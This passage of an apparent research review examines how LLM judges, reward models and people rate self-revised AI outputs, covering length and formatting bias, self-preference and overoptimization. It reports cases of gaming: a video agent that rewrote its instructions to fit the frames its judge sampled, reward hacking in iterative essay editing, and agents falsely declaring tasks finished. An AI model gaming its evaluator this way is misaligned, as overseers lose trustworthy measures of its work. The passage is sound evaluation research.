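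To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues changed how the reward models process an answer. Before scoring, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, as a "length direction", *p*. They then removed the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

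corrected *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

With this correction, AllenAI-Llama's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from a preference for length. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correction changed accuracy by at most about 2 points.

A reward model's bias can therefore inflate or hide the benefit of a longer revision. DeBERTa might reward padding, while AllenAI-Llama might mark down a revision that fixed a real error but used too many words. These effects were measured on mathematics solutions that were nearly three times as long, and their sizes may differ for a lightly revised letter or summary.

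### LLM judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded a short answer without adding new facts, typically from 64 words to 178. In another 25, a program had cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge going only by length would choose the longer version every time, while one going by content would choose the full answers but not the expanded ones.

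The bias score in the table is the share of the 50 expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of +0.40 means the longer answer won 70% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The "detailed prompt" included instructions to reason step by step and grade several criteria, and Soumik ran it with the answers in each pair in both orders.

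| Judge | Bias, simple prompt | Win rate of longer answer, % | Bias, detailed prompt | Full answer chosen over cut one, simple prompt, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72 | +0.56 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70 | +0.32 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62 | +0.36 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48 | +0.28 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44 | +0.14 | 100 |

All five judges recognised most of the complete answers, but three also favoured filler. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version by a net of only six pairs. With the detailed prompt, all five favoured the longer answer. Asking a judge to evaluate more carefully can therefore increase length bias.

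In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, which is a flaw in the test. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer wasn't always the one with the filler.

The Llama models' revisions in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* won 72.6% of comparisons. Longer answers won about as often here with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, so a win rate of about 70% is not, by itself, evidence of better content. The revisions' accuracy also rose, however, so they did more than add length.

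Crude padding doesn't work as well. Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answers three times over, and had it write long answers full of broad, unrelated details. With GPT-4 as the judge, both kinds of padded answer lost to ordinary answers more often than they won. The researchers propose that judges respond to the amount of information in an answer, which usually grows with length, as well as to qualities such as correctness and consistency. Filler that looks like explanation may pass for information more easily than obvious repetition does.

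Revisions may also add headings, bullet points and tables, and Soumik found that most of the judges had a stronger bias towards these than towards length. Equalising word counts would not remove this formatting bias. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges favoured the markdown version over plain prose, with bias scores between +0.40 and +0.76. GPT-4o's score was +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time.

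Checklists can favour length too, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each item. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models on 406 clinical scenarios, requesting concise, default or detailed answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 800 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length. The longer answers may have deserved the extra points, since they had room for more of the relevant medical facts.

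### Estimating the win rate at equal length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the revision would win if it were as long as the draft. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed a widely used version for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They fit a statistical model to the judge's choices:

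probability of a win = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term measures how good the tested model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the tanh function makes that effect level off as the length difference grows. After fitting the terms, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

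A simpler version is enough to show the idea. In this invented example, a judge compares 100 drafts with their revisions.

| Length of revision | Comparisons | Revision wins | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words shorter than draft | 20 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 50 words longer | 40 | 30 | 3 to 1 |
| 150 words longer | 40 | 36 | 9 to 1 |

1. The raw win rate is 76%, because the revision wins 76 of the 100 comparisons.
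2. The odds triple with every 100 extra words. A logistic regression expresses this as: log-odds of a win = 0.549 + 0.011 × extra words.
3. At equal length, there are no extra words, so the log-odds are 0.549. This corresponds to odds of about 1.73 to 1, or a win rate of 63%.

The revision's lead over an even split falls from 26 points to 13, so half of it went with length.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to human preferences. It compared summaries from models trained with human or LLM feedback against those from a baseline model without that training. The trained models' summaries averaged 161 and 164 characters, and the baseline's averaged 132. People preferred the LLM-feedback model's summaries 71% of the time, but an estimated 59% at equal length. For the human-feedback model, the figure fell from 73% to 61%. In dialogue, the same correction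 removed only 2 or 3 points. These summaries were not revisions, but they show that correcting for a modest difference in length can remove more than half of a model's lead over an even split, even when the judges are people.

The method works poorly when nearly all revisions are longer than their drafts. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if one model's answers are consistently longer, the data can't show how they would do at equal length. If the invented example had no shorter revisions, the straight-line formula would still give 63%, but a levelling-off curve like the one Dubois and colleagues used, with a scale of 100 words, would fit the remaining 80 comparisons just as well and give 49%. Only the 20 shorter revisions show which is right, because the curve predicts that just 23% of them would win, and half did.

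*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers to fill such gaps. An experimenter studying self-revision could ask for some revisions to be no longer than the draft.

### Matching lengths and setting a budget

Researchers can also compare only answers of matching length, instead of estimating the result at equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) kept only pairs that differed by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs per test. The win rates were 52% to 58%. With 100 pairs, 58% wouldn't be clearly above an even split. Such a strict filter also changes which revisions are compared, since those closest to the draft in length may mostly be light edits.

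Bell and colleagues tested Reflect-Reasoning, which produces 1.7 times as many output tokens as the prompted version. They gradually raised the length ratio their filter permitted, which kept more of the data, and win rates stayed largely the same.

Hu and colleagues matched lengths by preparing a reference answer to each question for every 200-word band up to 1,000 words, then comparing each test answer with the reference in its band. An experimenter could adapt this to self-revision by asking the model for a longer first answer and comparing it with a revision of about the same length. If the revision still won, its length couldn't be the reason.

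*JudgmentBench* (2026) goes further and reverses the difference in length. The researchers regenerate one of the two answers so that the one that was longer is now shorter by the same amount, then ask the same human raters to choose again. If *Q* is the advantage from quality and *L* the advantage from length, then:

- win rate before = 50% + *Q* + *L*
- win rate after = 50% + *Q* − *L*

If the rate fell from 70% to 60%, for example, *L* would be 5 points and *Q* would be 15. But *L* includes any useful content in the extra words, and regenerating an answer can change more than its length.

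In their summary study, Zarei and colleagues set a length budget before judging. Their four models first summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles without an enforced limit. Across four LLM judges, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

The researchers then required each summary's length to be within 10% of a target, set at a tenth of the article's length. When simply asked for a set number of words, GPT-OSS-120B met the target in 60% of first drafts and GLM-4.5-Air in only 7%. So the researchers used a program to count the words, send the model the size of its error and request another version, up to 100 times. All but 4 of the 800 summaries eventually met the target.

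With the budget in place, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs (55% to 59%, depending on the judge), and the average length gap between winners and losers fell to about one word. The number of rewrites a summary needed to meet the target had almost no relation to how well it did, so the repeated rewriting probably didn't cause the change.

The drop from 74% to 57% shows that length, or something that came with it, strongly influenced the judges. The 17 points were not necessarily all bias, because some of the longer summaries may have covered more of the article. A length limit on self-revision would test whether a model can improve an answer without making it longer, which is useful to know but isn't what most users ask for. A tight limit could also prevent real corrections, as short reply limits did in the tests with answer keys.

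### When the extra length is useful

Controlling for length can remove credit for real improvements as well as for padding. The pasta answer needs six more words to cover the part of the question it missed, so a judge who prefers the longer answer isn't necessarily biased. But if useful additions usually make revisions longer, a regression may attribute their value to length and subtract it.

Hu and colleagues found signs of this problem when they prompted GPT-4 to write in different ways and compared the results with its ordinary answers on AlpacaEval. The table shows the percentage win rates according to human judges and a GPT-4 judge.

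| Prompted style | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rates were closer to people's choices in every row. People clearly preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers, but the length-controlled win rate for these answers was no higher than for ordinary ones. When Hu and colleagues compared them with references of similar length, people preferred them 58.9% of the time and the judge 57.8%. About half of their lead among people remained after this matching, so the other half depended on the extra length or what it contained.

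Dubois and colleagues found that controlling for length made GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval depend less on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% across these instructions, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also brought AlpacaEval's model ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

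The two sets of results are compatible, because length control can make a ranking of many models more accurate and still misjudge a particular style of answer. Chatbot Arena compares models whose answers differ in many ways besides length. A draft and its revision come from the same model, and the added material may be the main difference between them. Length control is therefore more likely to remove real value when judges compare a draft with its revision.

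The true improvement also doesn't have to lie between the raw and length-controlled win rates. If a judge penalises length, even the raw rate can understate the benefit of a longer revision. If the revision adds both useful facts and padding, the true improvement can lie between the two, with the controlled rate too low and the raw rate too high. People may also be biased towards length, so a judge's agreement with them doesn't show how much of the extra text is useful.

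### What a study needs to report

Readers need the average lengths of drafts and revisions, and the share of revisions that are longer, to know whether length could affect judges' preferences. *XtraGPT* (2025), which tests models on revising academic papers, uses length-controlled win rates because raw ones become unreliable when judges favour longer text. Reporting both raw and length-controlled win rates would show how much of the preference is associated with length and how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

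Neither rate separates useful additions from padding, so a study also needs a padding-only control. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) provides a prompt that could produce one by having a model make a text about 50% longer with redundant phrasing and restated points, but no new facts, arguments or conclusions. For self-revision, the experimenter would pad each draft to the length of its revision, check that the padding added no new content, and have the same judge make three comparisons.

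| Comparison | If the judge rewards padding | If the judge rewards better content |
|---|---|---|
| Revision against draft | revision wins 70% | revision wins 70% |
| Padded draft against draft | padded draft wins 70% | padded draft wins 50% |
| Revision against padded draft | revision wins 50% | revision wins 70% |

The percentages are invented, and real results will usually fall between the two columns. The first comparison, which most studies of self-revision report, gives the same result in both cases. Telling the judge to ignore length doesn't replace the control, because the instruction may not work, and the padded drafts would show whether it did.

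## Re-scoring by other and stronger judges

Researchers have an outside judge score the same drafts and revisions to look for errors that the original judge shares with the writer. A padding-only control can't reveal these errors, though it can show that a judge rewards extra text. A gain that also appears under the outside judge is more likely to be real, but how much more likely depends on what the two judges have in common.

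### What should carry over to another judge

A simple additive account shows why a gain can shrink or vanish under another judge. It is an illustration, not an established model of how judges work. It divides the change in score from draft to revision into three parts:

change in score = change in quality + response to surface features + effect of shared errors

Any competent judge should notice a change in quality. But another judge may respond differently to surface features such as length, headings and tone, and may not make the mistakes that the writer and the first judge share, such as a false belief about the subject.

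In an invented example, someone asks how to cook a thick steak, and the draft answer is to sear it and finish it in the oven. The revision adds headings, a useful tip about checking the temperature in the thickest part, and the popular myth that searing seals in the juices. On a ten-point scale, the tip improves the answer by 0.4 points and the myth worsens it by 0.2, so quality rises by 0.2. The in-loop judge, which is the same model that wrote the answer, scores the myth as if it were true. It adds 0.3 points for the myth instead of deducting 0.2, an error of 0.5.

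| Part of the change | In-loop judge | Outside judge that knows the facts | Outside judge that believes the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Headings and length | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Error about the myth | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Under the better-informed outside judge, the gain is a third of the original, and half of that third comes from the headings and length. Under the other outside judge, it is three-quarters of the original. This seems to confirm the in-loop judge's verdict, although the answer is only 0.2 points better than before. Agreement between judges is therefore strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

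A real gain can also vanish because the outside judge scores it wrongly. If the better-informed judge deducted 0.4 points for the extra length, its total would be −0.2 even though the answer had improved. These cases can't be distinguished from the two totals alone. Having both judges score the draft with only the headings and padding added would help. Subtracting those results (0.5 and 0.2) from the original totals leaves 0.7 and 0.2, and the remaining gap of 0.5 comes from the error about the myth.

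Some judges overrate everything a particular model writes. This matters less for self-revision than for comparisons between models, because a judge that adds half a point to both the draft and the revision leaves the difference unchanged. Self-preference inflates the gain only if the judge overrates the revision more than the draft, for instance because the revision is closer to the judge's own style.

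### How much pressure one pass puts on a judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a model optimises its answers for an imperfect score. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, then optimised a language model against a proxy through best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then, with enough optimisation, fell. For best-of-n, they described the gold score with this formula:

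gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here, d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

A single pass may be too little optimisation for this to matter. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the better of two answers gives a d (the square root of the KL divergence) of about 0.44, compared with 2.4 for the best of 1,000. With so little selection, the true score usually rises along with the proxy score. A model that writes one revision and submits it doesn't select at all, so it has little opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses.

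But a model doesn't need to search for the judge's weaknesses if it already shares them. When one model both writes and judges, the same beliefs shape its critique and its score. In the steak example, the model treated the myth as true both when it added it to the answer and when it rewarded the answer for including it. A single revision can also move an answer far from the model's ordinary drafts, so the best-of-n distances are a poor guide to what revision can do.

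In *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026), a single round of revision produced an edit aimed at the judge. An agent rewrote instructions for making explainer videos after reading the judge's notes on earlier videos. The judge saw frames from 30%, 60% and 92% of the way through each scene, and one edit required the frames at those points to show different camera positions. A person noticed the edit and replaced it. The agent knew much more about its judge than a self-revising model usually does, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Longer loops carry the same risk. Pan and colleagues (2024) found that a judge's scores and human ratings diverged over repeated rounds of essay editing.

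### Self-preference

The best-known evidence of self-preference comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then evaluate summaries by themselves, by the other models and by people. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the rest with 73.5% accuracy. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The experiment compared summaries by different writers and included no revisions, so it doesn't show whether models are also biased between a draft and its rewrite.

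Xu, Zhu and colleagues examined self-revision directly in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024). They tested six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, and defined a model's bias as follows:

bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the output's measured quality)

All six models showed this bias. Repeated self-refinement made their text more fluent and easier to understand, but it also increased the bias. A growing bias is more serious than constant generosity because it adds to the apparent gain from revision. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. The experiments ran for many rounds, so they don't show how much bias a single pass would add.

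Newer studies compare judges from several families, and their results are mixed. In *Re-Search* (2026), which has models play a questioning game about research papers, three judges each rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. General leniency made a larger difference, with one judge, Gemma 4 31B, rating every model about 1.2 points higher than the others did. Removing each model's own-family judge from the panel changed the study's main measure, the benefit of naming the idea behind a paper, by at most 0.08 points. That benefit is the difference between two scores for the same model, so most of any constant favouritism cancels out, as it would between a draft and a revision.

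Changing the judge can still change which model wins. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked GPT-5.5 first among seven models on a sample of 50 dialogues, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 both ranked Qwen3.5 397B first on the same responses. Self-preference could explain the difference, but so could different judging standards. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked itself first among seven models, and two judges from other families agreed. GPT-5.4 did not score its own answers more leniently than the other models' answers, but the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

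### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

Self-preference might also make a model resist corrections to its own work. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this without an LLM judge by using simple requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each draft that broke a requirement, they found a small edit that fixed the problem without breaking another requirement. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation and without being told who had written the draft.

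| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejects the fix, % | Fresh model rejects the fix, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4 | 43.6 |
| All four | 85 | 15.3 | 20.4 |

Models rejected valid fixes to their own answers 5.1 points less often than fresh models did, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points less often to 2.7 points more often. Taken at face value, this suggests that writing an answer does not make a model much more likely to reject a valid fix to it.

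Guey and Bougault acknowledge a flaw in this comparison, however. The fresh model always came from a different family than the author model, so the results mix the effect of authorship with differences in strictness. Rejection rates ranged from 14% to 18% across author models and from 9% to 44% across fresh models. Much of the overall difference therefore comes from strict fresh models, and their strictness could hide some reluctance among author models to accept fixes.

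The test was also narrow. Guey and Bougault chose older, mid-range models because the strongest ones rarely fail these requirements, and they supplied the fixes, so the models were doing guided revision. A model that accepts a correction to its capitalization might still overrate its own essay, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier studies of self-preference in judging.

Authors rejected 39 fixes, and GPT-4o mini classified 38 of those rejections as objections to a flaw in the fix. One author complained that an edit added the required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. The program couldn't check the rhyme, so some of these rejections may have been good editorial decisions.

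Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its draft in a separate session so that it catches more errors. This is still self-revision if the same model writes and reviews. A new session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, such as a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, but not a false belief that the model holds in every conversation, so the model would probably miss the steak myth. Guey and Bougault could have separated the effects of the conversation and the model by also asking each model to judge its own draft in a new session.

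### Outside scores for revised work

Experiments that re-score a single self-revision with an outside judge are hard to find. The nearest example is Micah Zhang's *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), in which Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, wrote research ideas, refined them and scored the results. Its scores averaged 3.9 without refinement and 6.4 when it refined every idea. On a blinded sample of 72 ideas, judges from other model families also scored refined ideas higher, with an average of 6.87 compared with 5.31 for unrefined ones.

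The gain was about 2.5 points under the in-loop judge and 1.6 under the outside judges. The samples differed, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the gain transferred. The outside judges also disagreed about which refinement strategy produced the best ideas. Micah Zhang's scoring criteria emphasise details such as a named dataset, a baseline and a metric. A model can add these to a poor idea, and any judge that rewards them may then score it higher. The transfer is good evidence that the proposals became more complete, but weaker evidence that the research would succeed.

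In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested guided revision of whole papers in simulated peer review. GPT-5.5 reviewed machine-learning papers, some written by people and some by an AI research agent, and the agent revised low-scoring papers in response to the reviews. GPT-5.5 and two outside judges then scored the papers before and after revision on a ten-point scale.

| Judge | Human-written papers | Gain | AI-written papers | Gain |
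|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in-loop) | 4.99 → 5.29 | 0.30 | 5.37 → 5.80 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.21 → 5.47 | 0.26 | 5.73 → 6.00 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 → 6.04 | 0.27 | 5.65 → 5.92 | 0.27 |

For both kinds of paper, the measured gain was largest under the in-loop judge. Under the outside judges, it was nearly nine-tenths as large for human-written papers and just under two-thirds as large for AI-written ones.

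Some of the gain that transferred may not reflect better research. The human-written papers qualified for revision only if all three judges had scored them below 6. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, and a second review would tend to raise them even if nobody changed the paper. Surface features could also explain much of the gain. When Li and colleagues had a language model reword 40% of the text in human-written papers while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, about as much as the outside judges raised scores after a full revision.

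People also checked whether the revisions had addressed 174 criticisms that a text revision could address and that no longer appeared in the reviews of the revised papers. The revisions had addressed only 81 (47%). A judge may therefore stop mentioning a problem that is still there.

The study also shows that judges from three model families can share a preference that people lack. All three scored AI-written papers higher than human-written papers on the same topics. Li and colleagues then took the 15 pairs where the judges most favoured the AI-written paper, and asked people with graduate-level training in computer science to compare them without knowing who wrote which. These readers preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33%. The pairs were the most extreme ones, so people and judges probably disagree less on typical pairs. Even so, adding more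 judges wouldn't have corrected the error.

### Longer optimisation

Two other experiments tested much longer optimisation. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompts of a GPT-5.4 research agent over 240 trial runs. Smaller OpenAI models judged the agent's reports, mainly on whether the cited sources supported the claims. These judges were more lenient than Claude Opus 4.8, but on 12 tasks that both scored, the gain was larger under Claude (0.129 compared with 0.069, on a scale from 0 to 1). A lenient judge doesn't necessarily exaggerate an improvement, because it may be equally lenient before and after. Twelve tasks are too few to conclude that the gain really was larger under Claude.

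Changing the tasks reduced the gain much more than changing the judge did. The best prompt gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select it, but only 0.079 on 500 new tasks with the same judges. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to picking the highest-scoring prompt from a small, noisy test, which favours prompts that scored well by luck. The same problem arises in self-revision when a model writes several versions and keeps the highest-scoring one. Experimenters should score the chosen version again, even if they use the same judge. A single revision that the model always submits doesn't have this problem.

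In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite search queries. Part of its reward came from an LLM judge using a rubric based on experts' advice. Without seeing the rubric, two outside judges then graded answers that another model had written from the search results. Adding the rubric to the training reward raised the average grade from 0.743 to 0.755 when the answers drew on three passages, and from 0.753 to 0.762 when they drew on ten.

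These gains are small, but both judges gave higher grades with the rubric in every comparison. The judges had the correct answers, which makes it less likely that they shared the training judge's mistakes. Their average grades were far apart, at about 0.64 and 0.86, so the same judge needs to score both the draft and the revision for the difference between the grades to be meaningful.

### A preference that depended partly on order

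In Lin's video experiment, the apparent gain depended on how the judge scored the videos. After the agent rewrote the instructions once, Claude Sonnet compared old and new videos on eight topics, with three votes per topic. It preferred the new version by 11 votes to 1 on the topics the agent had worked with and by 8 to 4 on the others. But when it graded the videos separately against a rubric, the average grades barely changed.

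The order of the videos explains part of the discrepancy. Lin had alternated the order, always starting with the new version second, so it came second in two of every three votes. When Lin repeated the judging three times, Sonnet chose the second video in 81% of votes.

| Position of the new version | Votes for the new version |
|---|---|
| First | 14 of 24 |
| Second | 48 of 48 |

Lin concludes that there is no statistical support for a real improvement, because the new version won 14 of the 24 votes in which it came first, which isn't clearly more than half. That test is too strict, because a judge that favours the second video should pick an equally good first video less than half the time. The old version won none of the 48 votes in which it came first. Sonnet therefore did prefer the new version, favouring it consistently or mostly on five topics and choosing whichever video came second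 on the other three. Giving both orders equal weight lowers the new version's win rate from 86% to 79%, so the order explains only part of the preference.

The preference still doesn't show that the videos improved. Lin read all 16 scripts and found that the new ones had dropped thirteen facts and added six, with almost no change in length. The new video about the Battle of Red Cliffs, for example, no longer mentioned the alliance that won it. The judge couldn't easily detect such omissions because it was given only still frames and a summary of the storyboard. Two other Claude models, the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus, also preferred the new version on six of the eight topics, but they were shown the versions in the same unbalanced order. A different judge is unlikely to detect a missing fact if it is given the same incomplete material.

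In this experiment, the agent rewrote the instructions for making videos once, rather than revising a finished answer. This is closer to a single critique-and-revise pass than the two longer optimisations are, though the agent also had the judge's notes.

### What makes a judge stronger

A more capable model isn't always a better judge. In Lin's experiment, Haiku chose the second video in 67% of votes and Opus in 62%, but Sonnet, which is more capable than Haiku, chose it more often than either. The ranking of judges can also depend on how researchers measure judging ability. When Li and colleagues tested their three reviewers on 100 real conference submissions, GPT-5.5 predicted the most acceptance decisions correctly (80%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But Gemini's scores correlated more strongly with human reviewers' scores (0.59, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5.5).

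*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

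With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance and that no other model was clearly above it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general agent benchmarks.

The human labels are uncertain too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of their preferences. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. More time might have improved both the labels and the model's choices. The pairs were chosen to differ clearly in quality. A draft and its revision are often much closer, so a judge that struggles with these pairs is unlikely to be reliable on light revisions of similar proposals.

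Strong judges may also make the same kind of mistake. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on judging whether AI agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. On the hardest cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. The judges accepted failed runs much more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent declared that it had finished. A revision that confidently claims to have fixed an error might mislead several judges in the same way, though *OSReward* didn't test revisions.

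None of these experiments uses both weaker and stronger judges to score the same single-pass self-revisions. To test this, researchers could first measure how well each judge agrees with experts on the type of task, then have all the judges compare the same drafts, revisions and padded drafts in both orders. If the gain shrank as agreement with experts rose, the weaker judges' errors would be the likely cause of the difference.

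## Ratings by people

In blind comparisons, people usually prefer a revision to its draft, though often by less than an LLM judge does. In one study with many human raters, people mostly saw no further improvement after the first round of editing, and the judge scored the edited texts much higher than they did. In another study with many raters, people largely agreed with the judge. Neither study had people compare a model's own draft with a single revision of it, so a few smaller studies that come closer to that comparison are also relevant.

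### College essays edited over five rounds

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of the model acted as the judge, writing feedback and scoring the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and then overall. A second copy rewrote the essay using the feedback, and each essay went through five rounds. The prompts told the judge to suggest improvements even to good essays and told the editor to make real changes, so the model had no option to leave a finished essay unchanged. The model also started from a person's draft rather than its own.

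The researchers hired 23 raters, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three raters graded each version, using the same rubric as the judge. No rater saw two versions from the same series of edits, so none could reward an essay for having changed. The researchers also had the same model grade each version in a fresh session, without the earlier essays and feedback.

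When GPT-3.5 judged the essays within the editing dialogue, it gave the originals scores similar to the human raters', but it scored the edited versions much higher than they did. In the last round, the human raters' scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed about the same. When GPT-3.5 judged the essays in a fresh session, its scores stayed close to the human raters'. The model could therefore grade these essays much as people did, at least on average, but it scored the edited essays too high when the editing dialogue was in its context.

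One of the published examples is an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. GPT-3.5's first edit mostly paraphrased the essay, changing "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly", but the judge raised the score for detail from 5 to 8. The second edit added two sentences at the end about trust and inspiring others, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third edit returned the text unchanged, but the judge cut the score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in an in-loop judge's scores is noise.

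People's scores for the depth, detail and style of GPT-3.5's essays levelled off after the first edit or fell in the last few rounds. Only the grammar scores kept rising. People therefore saw some benefit from the first edit, which is the round relevant to a single pass, and the later rounds mostly added nothing or undid part of that benefit. The study is strong evidence against trusting the judge inside the editing loop over many rounds, but it isn't evidence that one round of editing fails.

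### Shared context and stronger models

Pan and colleagues gave the judge and the editor, two copies of the same model, either one or three earlier rounds of the dialogue each. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from people's when both copies had the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one copy had more rounds than the other, the difference between the judge's scores and people's was not statistically significant.

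The amount of context can't explain this pattern, because one copy had more to read in the mismatched settings than either copy had when both saw a single round. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the judge and the editor to misread the rubric in the same way. They tested the effect of sharing history but not this explanation, and they had only 23 series of edits per model in each setting.

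The four settings also can't differ during the first pass, when there is at most one earlier version to show, so the comparison doesn't measure how much shared context inflates the score of a single revision. An experimenter can easily avoid the problem by having the judge score the revision in a new session.

GPT-4's judge diverged less from people's ratings. It scored essays from the middle rounds higher than people did, but people's scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. A stronger model may be less prone to this divergence, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now very old.

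### Models trained to revise

Bell and colleagues' study of Reflect-Reasoning, from November 2026, gave a more favourable result. They trained five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write a draft, criticise it and revise it in line with principles supplied in the prompt. They then compared the trained models' final answers with two alternatives from the same models before training:

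- **Plain answers:** the untrained model saw the principles and answered once.
- **Prompted revision:** the untrained model drafted an answer, then kept or revised it.

The training also rewarded models for writing better drafts, so a trained model could beat the plain answers even if its revision added nothing. A win over prompted revision shows that training improved the whole process of drafting and revising, but it doesn't show that either kind of revision improved the draft it started from.

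Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to compare five pairs of answers each. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different family than the GPT models used as judges during training. The raters and the judge were both asked whether one answer followed the listed principles better or the two were similar. The table combines results across general, financial and medical principles, with ties counted as half a win.

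| Trained model compared with | Pairs | Win rate, majority of raters, % | Win rate, Opus, % | Opus gave the same verdict as the majority, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 65 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Prompted revision | 61 | 74 | 86 | 56 |
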